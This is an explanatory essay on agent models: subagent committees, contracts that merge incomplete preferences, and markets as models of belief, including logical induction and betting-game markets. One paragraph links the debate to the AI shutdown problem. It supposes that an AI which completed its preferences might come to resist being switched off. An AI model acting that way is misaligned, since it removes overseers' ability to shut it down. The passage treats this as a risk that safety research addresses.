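Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If they start with B, they will pay a cent to swap it for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B. They now have B again and are three cents poorer. Preferences without such a cycle are safe from this money pump, but they can't always be represented by a utility function.

*Why Subagents?* gives the example of a diner who likes pepperoni or mushroom pizza more than plain cheese, and likes a pizza with both toppings best. Between pepperoni and mushroom, the diner keeps whichever they already have, even if offered a cent to swap. No utility function fits these preferences. If one of the two had higher utility, the diner would give up the other for it, and if they had equal utility, the diner would be indifferent and would swap either for the other plus a cent.

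A committee does fit these preferences. Suppose one member cares only about pepperoni and another only about mushrooms, and they change the pizza only if neither objects. They will accept either topping on a plain pizza, but the member who would lose their topping will veto any swap between the two.

Wentworth argues that committees of this kind can reproduce any preferences without cycles, if the number of options is finite. The committee has one member for each ranking of the options that agrees with the agent's existing preferences. All the members approve a swap only if the new option is higher in every ranking, which happens only when the agent prefers it. The diner's committee needs two members, because the only open question is whether pepperoni or mushroom ranks higher.

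Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Suppose apples and pears cost $1 each, and Ann and Ben have $100 of wealth between them. Ann keeps three-quarters of her wealth in apples and the rest in pears, and Ben does the reverse. If Ann has $80 and Ben has $20, together they hold 65 apples and 35 pears. If Ben has the $80, they hold 35 apples and 65 pears. A single utility maximiser with $100 would have no reason to choose differently in the two cases, because the prices and the total wealth are the same.

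The distribution of wealth is a hidden state for an outsider who sees only prices and totals. Economists say such a market has no representative agent. Including the distribution in the description of the market doesn't produce a utility function either. Ann would veto any transfer of her wealth to Ben, and Ben would veto the reverse, so the market has no preference between the two distributions. Yet nobody can use the market as a money pump, because each member refuses trades that leave them worse off.

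Wentworth suspects that people are like this too, since their choices also depend on how they reached their present situation. One reader of *Why Subagents?* asks whether majority rule among subagents would be more natural for a mind than unanimity. Another replies that if some subagents can block a decision and the others hardly affect it, the result looks much like a committee that requires unanimity.

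All this concerns choices whose outcomes are certain. Wentworth conjectured that under uncertainty, a system that nobody can exploit would be equivalent to a committee of expected utility maximisers, each with probabilities as well as utilities. He called this "a wide-open problem" and said he had not started on it.

His theorem about logical induction involves uncertainty, but it doesn't prove the conjecture. It represents a system's prices, which are its beliefs, but not what the system wants or does. Its traders don't need to have utilities either. For example, a rule that buys one share of some sentence every day, whatever the price, is an efficiently computable trader and so belongs in the market. The counterparty M also makes trades that any sensible committee member would veto.

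### Would the members stay separate?

Nate Soares of MIRI, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, persuaded Wentworth that the 2019 argument had missed a reason for members who want money to sign contracts that remove their vetoes. Suppose Alice and Bob must both approve any trade, and an outsider is about to offer them one of two trades, with equal probability. One gives Alice $100 and costs Bob $1, and the other gives Bob $100 and costs Alice $1. If they wait for the offer, one of them will veto it. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever trade comes, each gains $49.50 on average.

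Wentworth conceded the point in *Why Not Subagents?* (June 2023), written with a colleague. He had claimed that nothing was wrong with incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked. He now accepted that they lead to a dominated strategy, one that does worse than another available strategy by the agent's own standards.

In the post's example, two friends, John and David, choose a pizza together. They start with cheese and get three offers to switch to a different pizza, accepting an offer only if both prefer the new pizza to the one they have. The post doesn't give the probabilities of the offers, so suppose that each offer is equally likely to be any of the four pizzas they don't have. The last three columns of the table show the chances, out of 64, of ending up with each pizza.

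| Pizza | David's utility | John's utility | No contract | Both give up a veto | Randomised contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 17 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 37 | 37 | 37 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom, John vetoes a swap to anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap to pepperoni. So they can get stuck with mushroom, even though swapping to anchovy and then to pepperoni would leave both better off.

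In the simplest contract, John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. This gives them a complete ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. With three offers, the contract raises John's expected utility by 7/64 but David's by only 1/64. With four offers, David would be worse off than without a contract, because he would lose his anchovy pizza too often.

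The solution in *Why Not Subagents?* is to randomise. John's concession makes anchovy more likely and David's makes it less likely, so some combination of probabilities leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged. Here, John always gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability 2/3, decided by a random draw when they sign the contract. The chance of anchovy stays at 9/64, while the chance of mushroom falls by 3/64 and the chance of pepperoni rises by the same amount. Each values pepperoni one point more than mushroom, so each gains 3/64 of a point in expectation.

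The same trick should work whenever a committee prefers one option to another but doesn't rank either of them against some third option. If there is no such trio, unranked options can share the same utility, and the committee already behaves like a utility maximiser. So if members keep signing contracts as long as there is something to gain, they end up as a single utility maximiser.

*Why Not Subagents?* presents this as a sketch and lists several weaknesses. John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but consider only the next pizza when they trade. That is odd for two people, but makes sense if a designer or evolution fixes their preferences in advance. If they did think ahead while trading, they might want a mushroom pizza only because a passing vegetarian would swap it for sausage. Its value to them would then change with the time left and with news about vegetarians, so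 they would have to agree on a whole policy instead of a fixed ranking. They might also disagree about which offers are likely, in which case there may be no pair of probabilities that suits them both. Perhaps they could make up the difference with bets or insurance.

The contract must also be binding. One time in three, the draw lets David keep his veto while John gives up his own, which leaves John's expected utility 5/64 lower than with no contract. John would then want to back out, and if he could, David would have no reason to sign.

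This may be one reason real markets haven't merged into single agents. *Why Not Subagents?* notes that most economists think real markets generally have no representative agent. If so, people should be able to make money by arranging the missing contracts and charging a fee, and the post asks economists why they haven't done this. Either they have overlooked a business opportunity, or such contracts usually cost more to write and enforce than they bring in. In the second case, a market of separate members describes real markets better than a single agent does, even if ideal traders would merge.

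In his discussions with Soares, Wentworth kept the narrower claim that many real systems, from bacteria to financial markets, can't be pumped for money but miss gains that their members could make by cooperating better. Soares agreed, but thought this mattered little for highly intelligent agents, which would find a way to take the gains.

### Can an agent keep incomplete preferences without loss?

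Other critics reject the concession. They argue that John and David do badly because of how they choose, and that an agent can avoid the loss without completing its preferences.

A single agent with the pair's shared preferences prefers pepperoni to mushroom but doesn't rank anchovy against either. Suppose it has a mushroom pizza and knows that it can swap mushroom for anchovy now and anchovy for pepperoni later. If it accepts only swaps to something it prefers, it refuses the first swap and keeps the mushroom pizza.

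Now suppose the agent compares whole plans instead. It can end up with mushroom, anchovy or pepperoni. It rules out mushroom, because another plan leads to pepperoni, which it prefers. It therefore accepts the first swap, and may then stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni. Neither result is worse than anything else it could have had. The agent avoids the dominated strategy without ranking anchovy against pepperoni or mushroom.

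Wentworth has objected that such examples use small, simple sets of choices, and that the problem would look different in a world with many more opportunities to trade. Defenders of the rule reply that it works for any number of choices if the agent can represent its situation as a tree of decisions and chance events. If the tree is wrong, the agent may make mistakes, but so might a utility maximiser with the same false beliefs.

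An agent that plans like this may look much like a utility maximiser while it carries out any one plan. But it may end up with anchovy after one plan and pepperoni after another, and still refuse to swap either for the other plus a cent. The argument in *Why Not Subagents?* therefore holds for agents that judge one swap at a time, but it doesn't show that every agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them.

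The dispute bears on the shutdown problem, which is the problem of designing a useful AI that doesn't resist being switched off. Wentworth returned to the subject because of a prize-winning idea by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which *Why Not Subagents?* describes as using incomplete preferences to make the shutdown problem tractable. Thornley proposes giving the AI no preference between being switched off earlier and later, so that it won't give up anything to influence the timing. If such an AI had a reason to complete its preferences, it might come to prefer one or the other, which would remove the safeguard.

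The concession weakens Wentworth's reason for preferring markets to utility functions as a general model of agents, at least when the agents are capable enough to make and keep agreements. It doesn't affect the theorem about logical inductors, because the traders in that theorem are fixed rules that can't make agreements.

### Markets as models of belief

A market is easier to defend as a model of an agent's beliefs than of its preferences, because facts can settle bets. Nothing comparable settles whether an agent should care more about pepperoni or mushrooms, so an agent built from a market would need another way to decide, such as a vote among its members.

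Later writers have pursued the idea of belief as a market without using Wentworth's theorem. LessWrong lists only six later posts that link to *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, and three of those are reviews or digests of a wider field.

*Market Logic II* examines which rules of logic would emerge in a market with none built in. Each good has a price between $0 and $1, and a market maker offers any contract it can supply without risk. Logical words then correspond to contracts. "Not G" pays $1 minus the value of G, "G or H" pays the higher of their two values, and "G and H" pays the lower.

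Suppose G is worth 40 cents. Then "not G" is worth 60 cents, and "not not G" is worth 40 cents, the same as G, as in ordinary logic. But "G or not G" is worth only 60 cents, although it is certainly true in ordinary logic, and the contradiction "G and not G" is worth 40 cents instead of nothing. These last two have their ordinary values of $1 and $0 only if G is worth exactly $0 or $1.

Another contract for "or" pays the sum of the two values, up to a limit of $1. This makes "G or not G" worth the full dollar, but "G or G" is worth 80 cents, twice as much as G. A follow-up, *Market Truth*, identifies the result as Łukasiewicz logic, which allows degrees of truth between true and false. *Market Logic II* tentatively suggests that this logic suits ideas that nobody has yet made precise.

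A logical inductor can't arrive at this logic, because its shares follow the rules of classical logic from the start. So the claim that beliefs are market prices doesn't specify which logic they follow.

*Market Truth* also proposes that evidence enter the market through a trader, rather than from outside as proofs do in logical induction. This trader has infinitely more money than the others and buys each theorem of Peano arithmetic once it has a proof, which holds the theorem's price at $1. A source of evidence with a finite budget might eventually run out of money, which makes little sense for something like a robot's camera.

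Infinite wealth would remove the content of Wentworth's theorem, however, because a counterparty that could never go broke would support any prices at all.

In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) object that logical induction depends on a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic. They would like a market to explain why we should trust such a theory, ideally because traders who rely on it make money. They also point out that logical induction makes no special use of the connection between a general claim and its instances.

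Their difficulty is how to settle bets on claims that no finite set of observations can prove or refute. Checking such a claim on larger and larger finite ranges can give the wrong answer. For example, it is false that some whole number is at least as large as every other. But the claim is true among the numbers up to 100, because 100 is the largest, and it is true up to any other limit for the same reason. A share that paid according to these checks would always be worth $1, even though the claim is false.

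Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh instead turn each share into a game between its holder and an opponent. The holder of a share in "some x has property P" can choose a finite list of candidates and exchange the share for one that pays if at least one of them has the property. For "every x has property P", the opponent chooses the list, and the new share pays only if they all have it. For example, if the claim is that for every number there is a larger prime, the opponent might choose 1,000, and the holder could answer with 1,009. Anyone can check that 1,009 is prime, so the holder wins $1. For the false claim that there is a largest number, the holder must name a number first, and the opponent wins by naming a bigger one.

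They build a market of programs that trade these shares and play the games, and they prove that none of the programs can exploit the market's prices. Every price converges to a limit, which is $1 if some program can always win as the holder and $0 if some program can always win as the opponent. But a claim can be true even if no program can find the winning moves, and if neither side has a program that can always win, they don't know what the limiting price means.

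The traders in this market together always buy as many shares in a claim as in its negation, so every bet has someone on the other side, as in Wentworth's construction. But Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove only that their own market resists exploitation. The counterpart of Wentworth's theorem would be that any unexploitable prices for these games must come from a market like theirs, and they don't show this.
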